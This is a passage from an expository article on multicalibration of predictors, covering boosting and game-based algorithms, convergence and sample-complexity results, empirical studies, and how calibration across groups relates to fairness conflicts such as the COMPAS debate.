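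A fast general method for multicalibration would therefore also solve weak agnostic learning quickly, which is believed to be hard. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under a cryptographic assumption, there is a constant t > 0 such that any algorithm for multicalibration over general families needs time at least on the order of |C|^t, where |C| is the number of groups. The assumption is, roughly, that some functions are quick to compute with a secret key but look random to every fast algorithm without it. For example, a family could have one group for each possible key, and the outcome could be 1 exactly for the members of one of these groups. A multicalibrated predictor would have to give this group high predictions. A fast algorithm that produced such a predictor could distinguish the function from a random one, which contradicts the assumption.

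This is a worst-case result, and many useful families have more structure than secret keys. But it explains why papers on multicalibration often assume that an auditor is available. Deng and colleagues, for example, count how often their algorithm calls the auditor but don't specify how long each call takes. The result also limits what an analyst can conclude when MCBoost stops. If the auditor is a decision tree, stopping shows only that the tree found no violation, and another method might still find one.

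### Boosting on level sets

*Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) describes an even simpler algorithm. It allows only predictions that are multiples of 1/m (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on when m is 10). The people who share a prediction form a level set. In each round, the algorithm fits an ordinary regression of the outcome on the covariates within each level set, replaces the shared prediction with the fitted values, and rounds them to the nearest multiple of 1/m. It repeats this with the new level sets until the squared error stops falling.

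This method predicts the outcome itself, so it does not need to compute residuals and use them as new labels. The two approaches are equivalent within a level set, because everyone in it has the same prediction v and the residual is Y − v.

The algorithm relies on a second description of multicalibration. Suppose that multiplying a function in a class by a constant, or adding a constant to it, always gives another function in the class, as is true of linear functions and regression trees. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that a predictor is multicalibrated for such a class exactly when, for every value v it predicts, no function in the class has a lower squared error than the constant v on the level set of v. If a function h has a violation a on a level set, adding some multiple of h to v reduces the squared error there by at least a²/E[h(X)²]. For the urban old in the four-cell example,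 a is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the average of h² is 0.25, so the reduction is 0.0025/0.25 = 0.01, as in the table above.

Multicalibration can therefore be tested with ordinary regressions. Globus-Harris and colleagues use the same result to prove that multicalibration implies p = p\*, the true probabilities, if the class of functions meets a weak learning assumption, and need not do so otherwise. The assumption is that on any part of the population where the true probabilities vary, some function in the class predicts the outcome better than the best constant does. Linear functions of location and age do not meet it, because the true rates vary across the four cells but no such function predicts better than the constant 0.4. A large class is not enough by itself either, since they note that the constant predictor is approximately multicalibrated even for a very large number of randomly chosen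 groups.

When a class fails the condition, the result can depend on how the algorithm proceeds. One example starts from the predictor that swaps the rates of the four cells, predicting 0.6 where the true rate is 0.2 and 0.2 where it is 0.6. Level-set boosting with linear regressions replaces both predictions at once and arrives at the true rates. MCBoost with a linear auditor corrects one range of predictions at a time. With a full step, it first lowers the predictions of 0.6 to 0.2, so everyone has the same prediction. The average rate among everyone is 0.4, so it then moves all the predictions to 0.4 and stops. Both results are multicalibrated for linear functions of location and age, but only level-set boosting gives the correct rate for each cell.

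### A game between a learner and an auditor

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, describe these methods as ways of playing a game. A learner chooses a predictor, and an auditor chooses a group, a range of predictions and a direction (too high or too low). The auditor wins the size-weighted error in that direction, and the learner loses the same amount. A predictor is therefore multicalibrated with tolerance α exactly when the auditor can't win more than α. A learner who knew p\* would lose nothing, because p\* has no error in any group and range.

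The players solve the game by playing it many times. A player can use a best response, which is the best possible reply to the other's current choice. Or a player can use a no-regret strategy, which adjusts its choices gradually so that, over many rounds, it does almost as well as the best fixed choice would have done. The combinations lead to different algorithms:

| Learner | Auditor | Result |
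|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Best response | A single predictor, as in the 2018 algorithm |
| No-regret | No-regret | A random mixture of predictors |
| Best response | No-regret | Predictions for data that arrive over time and may change |

The case in the top row leads to a second proof that the corrections work. In every round, the auditor picks the current predictor's worst violation. The fixed choice p\* would have had zero loss in every round, so a no-regret learner's average loss must come close to zero. The worst violation must therefore be small in at least one round, and the learner can keep the predictor from that round.

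Without a best-responding auditor, this last step fails. Averaging the predictions over the rounds, the usual way to solve a game, doesn't work here because it moves people into different ranges. Someone with a prediction of 0.2 in one round and 0.6 in another would get 0.4, which puts them among people neither predictor had grouped them with. The solution is to keep all the predictors and pick one at random for each use. That can be acceptable for a statistical estimate, but a patient may object to a risk score that depends on a random choice.

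Haghtalab and colleagues also improved the methods by treating them as one game and choosing better strategies. For outcomes with k possible categories, they reduced the number of calls to the auditor from the order of k/ε² to the order of ln(k)/ε², where ε is the tolerance. With 1,000 categories, ln(k) is about 7. They also constructed an algorithm whose size-weighted tolerance shrinks with the square root of a group's share of the population, though it needs moderately more data. If ε is 0.01 and a group makes up 1 percent of the population, the plain size-weighted tolerance sets no limit. The square-root version limits the error from any one range to an average of 0.1 over the group.

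### What MCBoost converges to

The distance argument shows that the corrections stop, but not which predictor they lead to. In 2026, Ye and Li identified that predictor for MCBoost. Let F be the set of all sums of multiples of the auditor's functions, including the limits of such sums. Under the conditions of their theorem, the loss never rises from one round to the next, and the predictions converge to the predictor with the lowest loss among those that equal the starting predictor plus a function in F. For squared error, this is the one closest to p\*. For other losses, such as the one used to predict quantiles, a generalized distance called a Bregman divergence replaces the squared distance.

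If the auditor has a fixed list of groups and adds a constant in each, F contains only weighted sums of the group functions, and more rounds cannot take the predictor beyond those sums. If the auditor uses trees, F can contain functions much more complex than any single tree. A tree that splits once on age gives two age bands, but a sum of k such trees can give k + 1. The guarantee that MCBoost reaches in the limit covers all of F, so it can protect groups that no single audit could describe.

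The result also depends on the starting predictor. With a linear auditor and a single range, the predictor that has the four cells the wrong way round stays unchanged, because its errors average out along location and age. Its distance D remains 0.16, four times that of the constant predictor.

The theorem requires that in every round the auditor finds a function whose correlation with the errors, relative to the function's size, is at least a fraction κ of the highest that any function in F achieves. This can be demanding, because F contains sums and the auditor finds one function at a time. If the auditor can correct only one cell per round, and all cells have the same size and the same amount of error, κ is 1/2 at the start with four cells and about 0.03 with 1,000. It can even be zero. When MCBoost with several ranges turned the wrong-way-round predictor into a constant 0.4, it lost the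 distinction between the two kinds of cell. F still contains a function from the first round that separates them, but the linear auditor can no longer find it, so the theorem doesn't apply. Ye and Li's method has an option to sort people by their original predictions throughout, which in this example keeps the two kinds apart and leads to the true rates.

If κ stays above zero and the loss is smooth, the excess of the loss over its limit after B rounds is at most proportional to 1/B, so halving the bound takes twice as many rounds. Squared error has a stronger property, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the slope of the loss can be small only near the minimum. Ye and Li prove that each round then multiplies the excess by at most a constant below 1, which is 1 − κ²/4 for squared error. By this bound, about 24 rounds are enough to reduce the excess to a thousandth of its initial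 value if κ is 1, and about 2,760 if κ is 0.1. These bounds are cautious, since a tree auditor that finds the errors in the four cells exactly has κ = 1 and needs only one round with a full step.

The rates assume that each round uses a particular step size and that, after some round, the algorithm no longer has to cut off predictions at 0 or 1. In practice, analysts often use a small fixed step and may have to stop early to avoid fitting noise.

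**The stopping rule.** MCBoost stops when Δ, the largest violation it found divided by the typical size of the function, is at most α in the check set. Ye and Li prove that, with enough data, this happens after a number of rounds on the order of 1/α² at most, and on the order of log(1/α) for squared error. More importantly, the rule certifies more than the functions the auditor tried. For every h in F, when the algorithm stops,

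|E[h(X)(Y − p(X))]| ≤ (2α/κ) · √E[h(X)²].

The factor 2 allows for sampling error. For a group that makes up a share π of the population, the square root on the right is √π, so the average error within the group can be at most 2α/(κ√π). With α = 0.01 and κ = 1/2, this limit is 0.08 for a group with a quarter of the population and 0.4 for one with 1 percent. An analyst chooses α but usually does not know κ, and so knows that the limit is proportional to α but cannot calculate it.

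## When is multicalibration worth the data it costs?

For each correction, the analyst has to estimate an average from labelled data, using only the members of one group with predictions in one range. Suppose a group makes up 5 percent of the population and a tenth of its members have predictions between 0.3 and 0.4. Then only one person in 200 counts towards the estimate. Estimating a rate to within about 0.05 takes about 1/0.05² = 400 people, so the analyst needs about 80,000 labelled records for this one estimate.

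### Checking a predictor and learning one

If someone fixed the predictor in advance, the same records can serve for many groups and ranges. Each further check adds a chance that some estimate is far off, but the data needed to guard against this grow only with the logarithm of the number of checks. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, proved a bound of this form for a finite class H of predictors. With high probability, the estimated errors of all predictors in H are within ε of the true ones if the number of records is on the order of

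log(|C| · |H| / (δλ)) / (ε² γ ψ).

Here δ is the probability of failure, λ is the width of the ranges, γ is the smallest group's share of the population, and ψ is the smallest share of a group that a range must contain to count. The original analysis of the 2018 algorithm had ε³ and (γψ)^1.5 in the denominator. In the example above, the main factor falls from about 23 million to 80,000, and Shabat and colleagues showed that it cannot fall further.

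Because the bound covers all of H, an analyst can choose a predictor from H after seeing the data. Covering all of H adds the term log|H| to the bound. If H contains every possible predictor, one of them matches every outcome in the sample, whatever its errors on other people. A correction algorithm has a milder version of this problem because it builds its predictor from the data. Suppose 100 rural people have a true rate of 0.40 but, by chance, 45 of them have the outcome. The algorithm sets their prediction to 0.45. Checking the same 100 people again would show no error, although the prediction is 0.05 too high for everyone else like them.

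Using new data in every round would solve this, but it multiplies the data needed by the number of rounds. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, prove that an algorithm can also reuse one sample if it is large enough. Their bound covers every sequence of corrections the algorithm could make. The algorithm makes at most on the order of 1/ε² corrections, so the logarithm of the number of sequences is also of that order, and the sample has to grow as 1/ε⁴. Methods that use new data in each round need about the same total. Ye and Li give a much smaller requirement for reuse, growing as 1/α² apart from logarithmic factors. Their formula includes the complexity of the auditor's functions but has no term for the number of possible sequences, so the larger figure is safer for planning.

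Checking has less of an advantage over learning when the measure is the ordinary error, summed over all predicted values. Okoroafor shows that about (d + m)/ε² records are enough to estimate this error for a predictor with m values. Here d is the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of people whom its groups can divide in every possible way. If m is around 1/ε, an algorithm with unlimited computing time can learn from the same amount of data. Checking might need less, since the proven minimum is only on the order of √d/ε².

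### How much data does learning take?

Most of the 2026 results use the ordinary error, and a rough calculation suggests how much data it requires. Suppose predictions are rounded to a grid with spacing 1/m, which adds an error of about 1/m. If n people are spread evenly over the m values, each value has n/m people, and the noise in its average outcome is about √(m/n). To keep both errors near ε, m must be about 1/ε and n about m/ε² = 1/ε³.

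*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina and colleagues, April 2026) proves that no method can need fewer than about 1/ε³ records in general, apart from logarithmic factors. The constant predictor needs only about 1/ε², because it requires only the overall average. The proof uses about 1/ε types of people, with outcome rates that rise from one type to the next, and a small family of groups for which a multicalibrated predictor must be nearly right about the types on average. Learning one type's rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² records, so learning all the rates takes about 1/ε³.

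The result applies when the number of groups may grow as any fixed power of 1/ε, and even growth as a power of log(1/ε) is enough for the lower bound. If the number of groups stays fixed while ε shrinks, 1/ε² records suffice, because k groups divide the population into at most 2^k cells and the analyst can predict the average in each. Predicting cell by cell is practical for three groups, which form at most eight cells, but not for 20, which can form about a million.

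Collina and colleagues also show that 1/ε³ is enough. In the same measure, the earlier guarantees were 1/ε⁷ for the 2018 algorithm and 1/ε¹⁰ for level-set boosting. But their method produces a randomized predictor, and fixing its random choices in advance can ruin calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of people, one that never has the outcome and one that always does. For the first type, the predictor outputs 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. For the second type, it outputs 2/3 with probability 2/3, and 1/3 otherwise. The outcome occurs for a third of the people given 1/3 and two-thirds of those given 2/3, so the predictor is calibrated. If each type's prediction is instead fixed at either 1/3 or 2/3, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

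The difficulty arises only for covariate profiles that many people share, and for these the data also contain information about the true rate. Noarov and Roth use this information to compute a confidence interval for each repeated profile, which is narrower for more common profiles. They then restrict the random predictions to values near that interval, so fixing the random choices does little harm. In June they proved that a deterministic predictor needs only about 1/ε³ + log|C|/ε² records, the same as a randomized one.

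**Large families.** These methods go through the groups one by one. In October, Okoroafor studied algorithms that can access the family only through empirical risk minimization (ERM), the routine that finds the best-fitting group. His algorithm needs about d/ε³ records, compared with 1/ε³ + d/ε² for an algorithm that can list the groups, or a finite set that approximates them. He also proved that, for d between about 1/ε and a fixed power of 1/ε, no algorithm that makes a reasonable number of calls to the routine can do better. With ε = 0.1 and d = 100, the main terms are 100,000 and 11,000, so avoiding the list takes about nine times as much data.

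A hospital may want to predict both how long a patient will stay and how uncertain that is. Variance cannot be multicalibrated alone. If one patient always stays one day and another always stays two, each has a variance of zero, but the pair has a variance of 1/4, so a prediction of zero is right for each patient and wrong for the pair. Predicting the mean as well solves this, because the two patients then get different predictions. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, August 2026) proves that k such quantities, each defined relative to the ones before it, require about 1/ε^(k+2) records for k of at least 2, under regularity conditions. Predicting mean, variance and skewness therefore requires about 1/ε⁵ records.

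**Weaker conditions.** *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that, for small families of tests, combining multiaccuracy with ordinary calibration requires about 1/ε^2.5 samples with a randomized predictor and 1/ε^(8/3) with a deterministic one. Multiaccuracy alone requires only about log|C|/ε², by a theorem of Noarov and Roth about finite families. This helps the planner who wants averages in other districts, because the 2022 theorem about new populations relies on multiaccuracy.

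The following figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios between them are informative:

| Requirement | Records needed | With ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration, or multiaccuracy | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Both together, randomized predictor | 1/ε^2.5 | 1,800 |
| Both together, deterministic predictor | 1/ε^(8/3) | 2,900 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration for mean and mean absolute deviation | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
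| Multicalibration for mean, variance and skewness | 1/ε⁵ | 3,200,000 |

### Predictions made one at a time

In online prediction, cases arrive one after another, and the forecaster cannot assume that later cases resemble earlier ones. Known algorithms keep the total multicalibration error after T predictions to about T^(2/3), which is 10,000 after a million predictions, or 0.01 per prediction. Ordinary calibration allows a slightly smaller exponent because the forecaster can make some errors cancel.

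*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proved that cancellation does not help with multicalibration. In the hard case, the covariates reveal the true probability of each outcome, and there are three groups: predictions well above this probability, predictions well below it, and the rest. A forecaster who often strays from the true probabilities accumulates errors of the same sign in one of the first two groups, while one who stays close to them accumulates random noise in the third. Either way, the total error is at least on the order of T^(2/3).

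These three groups depend on the predictions. If groups may depend only on covariates, a family of about (log T)³ groups gives the same bound up to logarithmic factors. A fixed number of such groups doesn't, because the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups. The result settles the exponent for online multicalibration and shows that it is strictly harder than ordinary calibration. An average error of T^(−1/3) also corresponds to 1/ε³ predictions for an average error of ε, so by this measure arbitrary sequences are no harder than random samples.

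### Does ordinary training already do the job?

The extra data multicalibration needs matters less if a well-trained model is multicalibrated anyway, and there is a reason to expect this of large neural networks. Suppose training finds the network of its size with the lowest squared error in the population, and small networks can compute the groups. If the trained network has a violation of α, a somewhat larger network could contain both it and a correction, which would lower the squared error by at least α². The limit on the number of corrections applies here too, so with α = 0.05 this can happen at most 100 times as the network grows step by step. The best network therefore has such a violation at no more than about 100 of these sizes.

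Błasiok and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023). Hansen, Devic and colleagues point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) that the proof relies on an idealized optimization procedure. Real training uses a finite sample and may not find the best network.

Hansen and colleagues studied this question on nine datasets: five tables of data about people (on income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical expenditure), two text datasets and two image datasets. They defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups in each, such as black women or married people over 60, and each group contained more than 0.5 percent of the data. On the tables, they trained simple neural networks, decision trees, random forests, support vector machines, naive Bayes classifiers and logistic regressions.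 They set aside between 5 and 100 percent of the training data for post-processing, and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times. For the text and images, they used larger networks, including transformers, and set aside 0, 20 or 40 percent.

Their main measure was a smoothed calibration error in the worst group. These are the averages for the medical expenditure data, with the best settings for each method:

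| Model | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | 2018 algorithm | Game-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

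Isotonic regression is an older method that adjusts predictions with a single rising curve and ignores groups. For the first three models, no method brought a statistically significant improvement. The other three were poorly calibrated to begin with and gained a lot from multicalibration. The 2018 algorithm has the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5 percent, in every row. Its best setting probably used all the training data for the correction and none for the model. If so, it replaced the models instead of correcting them.

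The remaining errors of about 0.08 may be partly due to chance. This dataset has about 10,000 records, so the smallest groups could have as few as 50 people, and the observed rate among 50 people typically differs from the true rate by 0.05 or more.

The mortgage data were an exception among the tabular datasets, because multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions. Multicalibration also helped more often on text and images, where the 2018 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The largest reduction was from 0.07 to 0.02, for a vision transformer on images of tissue. But for a language model that classified toxic comments, isotonic regression reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the 2018 algorithm reduced it only to 0.043. The errors were large enough to be worth correcting,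 but some were not specific to groups.

Later evidence mostly agrees. Futami and Ishida used four of the same tables and six types of model, and found that correcting the models with ordinary labels did not always reduce their multicalibration error, partly because it was already small. *MCGrad* (2025) presents a method for web-scale data and compares it with isotonic regression and the 2018 algorithm on public datasets, including the bank marketing data. Datasets of this size are a weak test of the method, because data are much less scarce at web scale.

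Language models can also give confidence scores, which estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Detommaso and colleagues multicalibrated such scores in 2024. Ye and Li report that the groups came from clusters of similar texts or from labels that a language model assigned. Hansen and colleagues report that the standard algorithm easily overfitted, meaning it fitted noise in the sample, and that Detommaso and colleagues dealt with this by stopping early and adapting the ranges of predictions. Detommaso and colleagues aimed to improve the scores overall, so their work does not show how much protected groups would gain.

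The case for correction is stronger when a model learned from weak labels. A clinic, for example, may know which patients have a confirmed disease but not who else is ill. Futami and Ishida show that such data are still enough to measure a group's error if the confirmed cases are typical of all cases and the overall rate is known. Suppose that 10 percent of the population is ill, 30 percent of confirmed patients are rural, and 20 percent of the population is rural. Then 3 percent of the population is both rural and ill, so the rate of illness among rural people is 0.03/0.20 = 0.15. The clinic can then calculate that an average prediction of 0.20 for rural people is 0.05 too high, without finding out who else is ill.

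In their experiments, estimates from this kind of data were mostly close to those from complete labels. Models trained on weak labels had larger multicalibration errors and usually gained more from correction. However, the method depends on the assumed overall rate. If 12 percent of the population were ill instead of 10, the rural rate would be 0.18, and most of the apparent error would disappear.

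### Why finer groups can raise the overall error

Correcting a violation always reduces the squared error in the population, but Ye and Li's simulations show that this can fail in a sample. Ye and Li started from a linear model with five continuous and two yes-or-no covariates, and corrected it with a tree auditor, using one or four demographic groups and one, two or four ranges of predictions. Finer divisions improved calibration within groups but could slightly increase the overall error. At the best stopping point, MCBoost had a lower error than the uncorrected model, but ordinary boosting, which optimizes only overall accuracy, had the lowest error.

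Correcting a group's predictions can improve its calibration on average while making the individual predictions less accurate. Suppose a group has 500 people in the sample, with outcome rates near 0.4 and predictions that are all 0.05 too low. This error adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the average squared error. If the analyst corrects ten ranges of predictions separately, each correction relies on 50 people. The variance of a single outcome is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so noise in the corrections adds 0.24/50 = 0.0048 to the average squared error, almost twice as much as the original error did. But the noise partly cancels across the ten ranges, so the average error for the whole group falls from 0.05 to about √(0.24/500) = 0.022.

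Correcting a cell of n people reduces the squared error only if the squared bias exceeds 0.24/n. If the bias is 0.05, the cell needs at least 97 people. With unlimited data, the noise would vanish and the correction would reduce the squared error by the full 0.0025.

Stopping early limits overfitting, because the first corrections tend to remove the largest biases and later ones increasingly fit noise. In Ye and Li's simulations, the best stopping point depended on the sum of the step sizes and hardly at all on the size of each step, and it came later in larger samples. Three-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on two thirds of the data and tests on the rest, was a reliable way to choose the stopping point. Stopping when the error on a separate dataset no longer improved worked slightly worse, because the data used for monitoring couldn't be used for training.

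### When to post-process, and with how much data

An analyst can first train the model as usual and compare its error in each group with the error that chance would produce. This requires data the model has not seen, because a flexible model may look perfectly calibrated on its own training data. If a group's error is clearly larger than chance would produce, isotonic regression is worth trying first, as Hansen and colleagues recommend, because it is fast and needs no tuning. Multicalibration is worth considering if a substantial error remains and the group has enough data to correct it.

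Hansen and colleagues found no single best share of data to set aside for the correction. For neural networks on the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest with 40 percent set aside, but accuracy was highest with 10 percent, about two percentage points above its level with 40 percent. Reusing the training data for the correction worked about as well as setting data aside for most models on the mortgage data, but on the credit data it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.10.

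The size of the bias is a better guide to how much data to set aside than a fixed percentage. A reasonable rule is to have enough people in each cell for the standard error to be at most half the bias. For a bias of 0.05 and rates near 0.4, that means 4 × 0.24/0.0025 = 384 people per cell. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population, correcting its average then takes about 7,700 records, and correcting ten equally common prediction ranges separately takes about 77,000. An analyst with 200,000 records would have to set aside 4 percent of them to correct the average or 38 percent to correct the ten ranges, plus some for a final test. An analyst with 20,000 records can correct only the average, which is still enough for a planner who needs to know how many beds a district will require.

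## Is multicalibration a guarantee of fairness?

A score can be calibrated on a disadvantaged group and still hurt its creditworthy members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of the group would repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1. The average is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so giving everyone in the group a score of 0.3 is calibrated on the group. A lender who requires a score of at least 0.5 would then refuse the whole group, including the quarter who are likely to repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration to prevent this. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) gives redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods, as a real example of a calibrated rule that discriminates.

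Multicalibration blocks this if the family contains the creditworthy quarter, whose prediction then has to rise to 0.9. A group that roughly matches the quarter can be enough. If 80 percent of the people in some group in the family are creditworthy, the group's rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and they all get their loans. This holds whether the lender was lazy or malicious. The lender also doesn't have to single out people by race or sex, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note can be illegal.

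Multicalibration was proposed to address only discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from data. It takes the recorded outcomes and covariates as given. Most objections to it as a standard of fairness concern problems outside that scope.

### Calibration against equal error rates

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. Critics replied that the score was well calibrated for both groups. Both findings were correct, and two papers soon showed that the conflict between them was mostly unavoidable.

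Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered calibration within each group together with a condition called balance. Balance requires that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who don't have it. The conflict takes only a few lines to derive. Let μ be the share of a group that has the outcome, a the average score of these people, and b the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to μ, so μa + (1 − μ)b = μ, which rearranges to

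b / (1 − a) = μ / (1 − μ).

If a and b are the same in both groups, the left side is too, but the right side differs whenever the groups have different rates. The only exception is a = 1 and b = 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for yes-or-no ratings:

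FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the group's reoffending rate, and PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. In the COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If a rating had a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants.

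These results also apply to multicalibration. It implies calibration in every group of the family, so the conflict arises for any two of those groups with different rates.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reply that unequal error rates need not be a sign of discrimination. In their example, a forecaster predicts ten winter days a year ahead, giving each day a 0.8 chance of rain in city A and 0.2 in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts were about as good as they could be. They still violate balance, because the dry days in A had a forecast of 0.8 and those in B had 0.2. The mayor of A may complain that her dry days were just as dry as B's, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, and A was the wetter city.

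This reply defends the forecaster, but it doesn't settle how the forecasts may be used. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one," and considers a court that imposes a longer sentence on anyone rated high risk. If the rating adds twelve months, then with the rates above, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants serve on average about two months (0.16 × 12) more than white defendants. When a high-risk rating brings support instead of punishment, the same imbalance could count as an advantage.

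*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) distinguishes a model's fairness from the justice of decisions, and treats calibration by group as a property of the score alone. A court could keep the calibrated score and change the penalty. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest applying corrective measures to a predictor after multicalibrating it.

### Which conditions cost accuracy

The true probabilities p\* are calibrated in every group, so a predictor can become multicalibrated and more accurate at the same time, as the proof about the corrections showed. But p\* is usually not balanced. In the rain example, nothing distinguishes one day from another within a city, so balance requires the same average forecast in both cities. The most accurate forecast that meets this requirement is 0.5 everywhere, which raises the average squared error from 0.16 to 0.25 and hides that one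 city is wetter.

*Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* describes another way to reconcile calibration with error rates: ignoring the individual information of some randomly chosen people. According to the review, this is a poor fit for courts and hospitals because those people no longer get individual predictions and the model becomes less accurate.

In some cases, few people would want equal error rates. Tay-Sachs disease is rare in general but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that a genetic testing company should not lower its predictions for Ashkenazi customers to equalize false positive rates. The company also should not rely on ancestry alone. Multicalibration would make it look for differences in risk within both the Ashkenazi and general populations.

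Kearns and colleagues independently developed their remedy for fairness gerrymandering at about the same time. Like multicalibration, it protects a large family of subgroups, but it requires roughly equal acceptance rates or false positive rates across them. It defines the subgroups using only protected attributes, whereas multicalibration can use any covariate. In one experiment, on a dataset about communities and crime, each group consisted of everyone for whom some weighted sum of 18 protected attributes exceeded a threshold. They found classifiers that had nearly equal false positive rates across all such groups and still predicted better than a trivial rule.

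Unfairness to groups defined by a combination of attributes is common in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes a 2019 study in which standard fairness corrections often satisfied their conditions for single attributes but left substantial violations in these combined groups.

Adding groups to a calibration requirement never forces a predictor away from the true probabilities p\*, which meet every calibration condition, but adding groups to an error-rate requirement can. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example of two populations of students. In one, the strongest students apply to engineering, and in the other, to business. Even if the true chances of success are balanced between the populations as a whole, forcing balance among business applicants and among engineering applicants separately would hurt qualified students in both populations.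 On the other hand, Kearns and colleagues constrain the decisions themselves, which calibration leaves open.

### Face images and clinical risk scores

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, tested the weaker condition on gender classification. They trained a neural network on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, where it reached an accuracy of 98.4 percent, and then corrected it using two other sets of faces. Their auditor was a ridge regression on a compressed encoding of each image. It had no information about race or skin colour, and it saw gender only as the outcome to predict. For comparison, they also retrained the last two layers of the network on the same data, which requires access to its inner workings. These are the error rates in percent:

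| Test set and group | Original | Corrected | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set, everyone | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Balanced set, dark-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Balanced set, men | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Unbalanced set, women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| Unbalanced set, black women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| Unbalanced set, men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

The balanced set is small. Its test part had 415 people, including about 88 dark-skinned women, so the correction reduced the errors in that group from about 35 to 11. The correction used only 855 labelled faces.

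Men did worse in both sets after the correction. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou prove what they call a do-no-harm guarantee, but the name overstates the theorem, which allows the error in an audited group to triple and then adds a further margin. On the unbalanced set, an increase from 0.7 to 2.1 percent would be within the guarantee even if that margin were zero. Many people would accept this trade-off, since overall accuracy improved and men remained far better off than women.

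Gender classification is also an easy case for reconciling the different standards of fairness. An image nearly determines the label people give it, so prediction can be almost perfect, and perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. Illness and loan repayment are much harder to predict.

The clinical study by Barda and colleagues is closer to the usual case. They recalibrated the cardiovascular and fracture scores across subpopulations with at least 5,000 members, and tested the result on the 30 percent of patients whose records were held out from the algorithm. A 2019 talk abstract on SlidesLive reports calibration-in-the-large, which compares average predictions with average outcomes and is ideally 1. After the correction, the 20th and 80th percentiles across subpopulations were 0.97 and 1.07 for the cardiovascular score and 0.95 and 1.03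 for the fracture score. The variance between subpopulations fell by 98.8 percent for the cardiovascular score and 95.7 percent for the fracture score.

The correction did not make the scores worse at ranking patients by risk. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a random patient who has the outcome scores higher than a random patient who doesn't. It rose by 0.12 and 0.31 percent. These gains are tiny, so although the correction adjusted the predicted level of risk in each subpopulation, it hardly helped to tell patients apart.

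*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, notes that Barda and colleagues did not validate their results at an independent institution. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (2025), Kapash, Barda and colleagues set out to test whether multiaccuracy continues to protect subpopulations when the data change over time or between places. They write that theory suggested it would, but that nobody had tested this empirically.

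### When the recorded outcome is the problem

A predictor can be calibrated in every group for an outcome that is a biased measure of what matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the algorithm automatically selected, and would have made up 46.5 percent without the bias.

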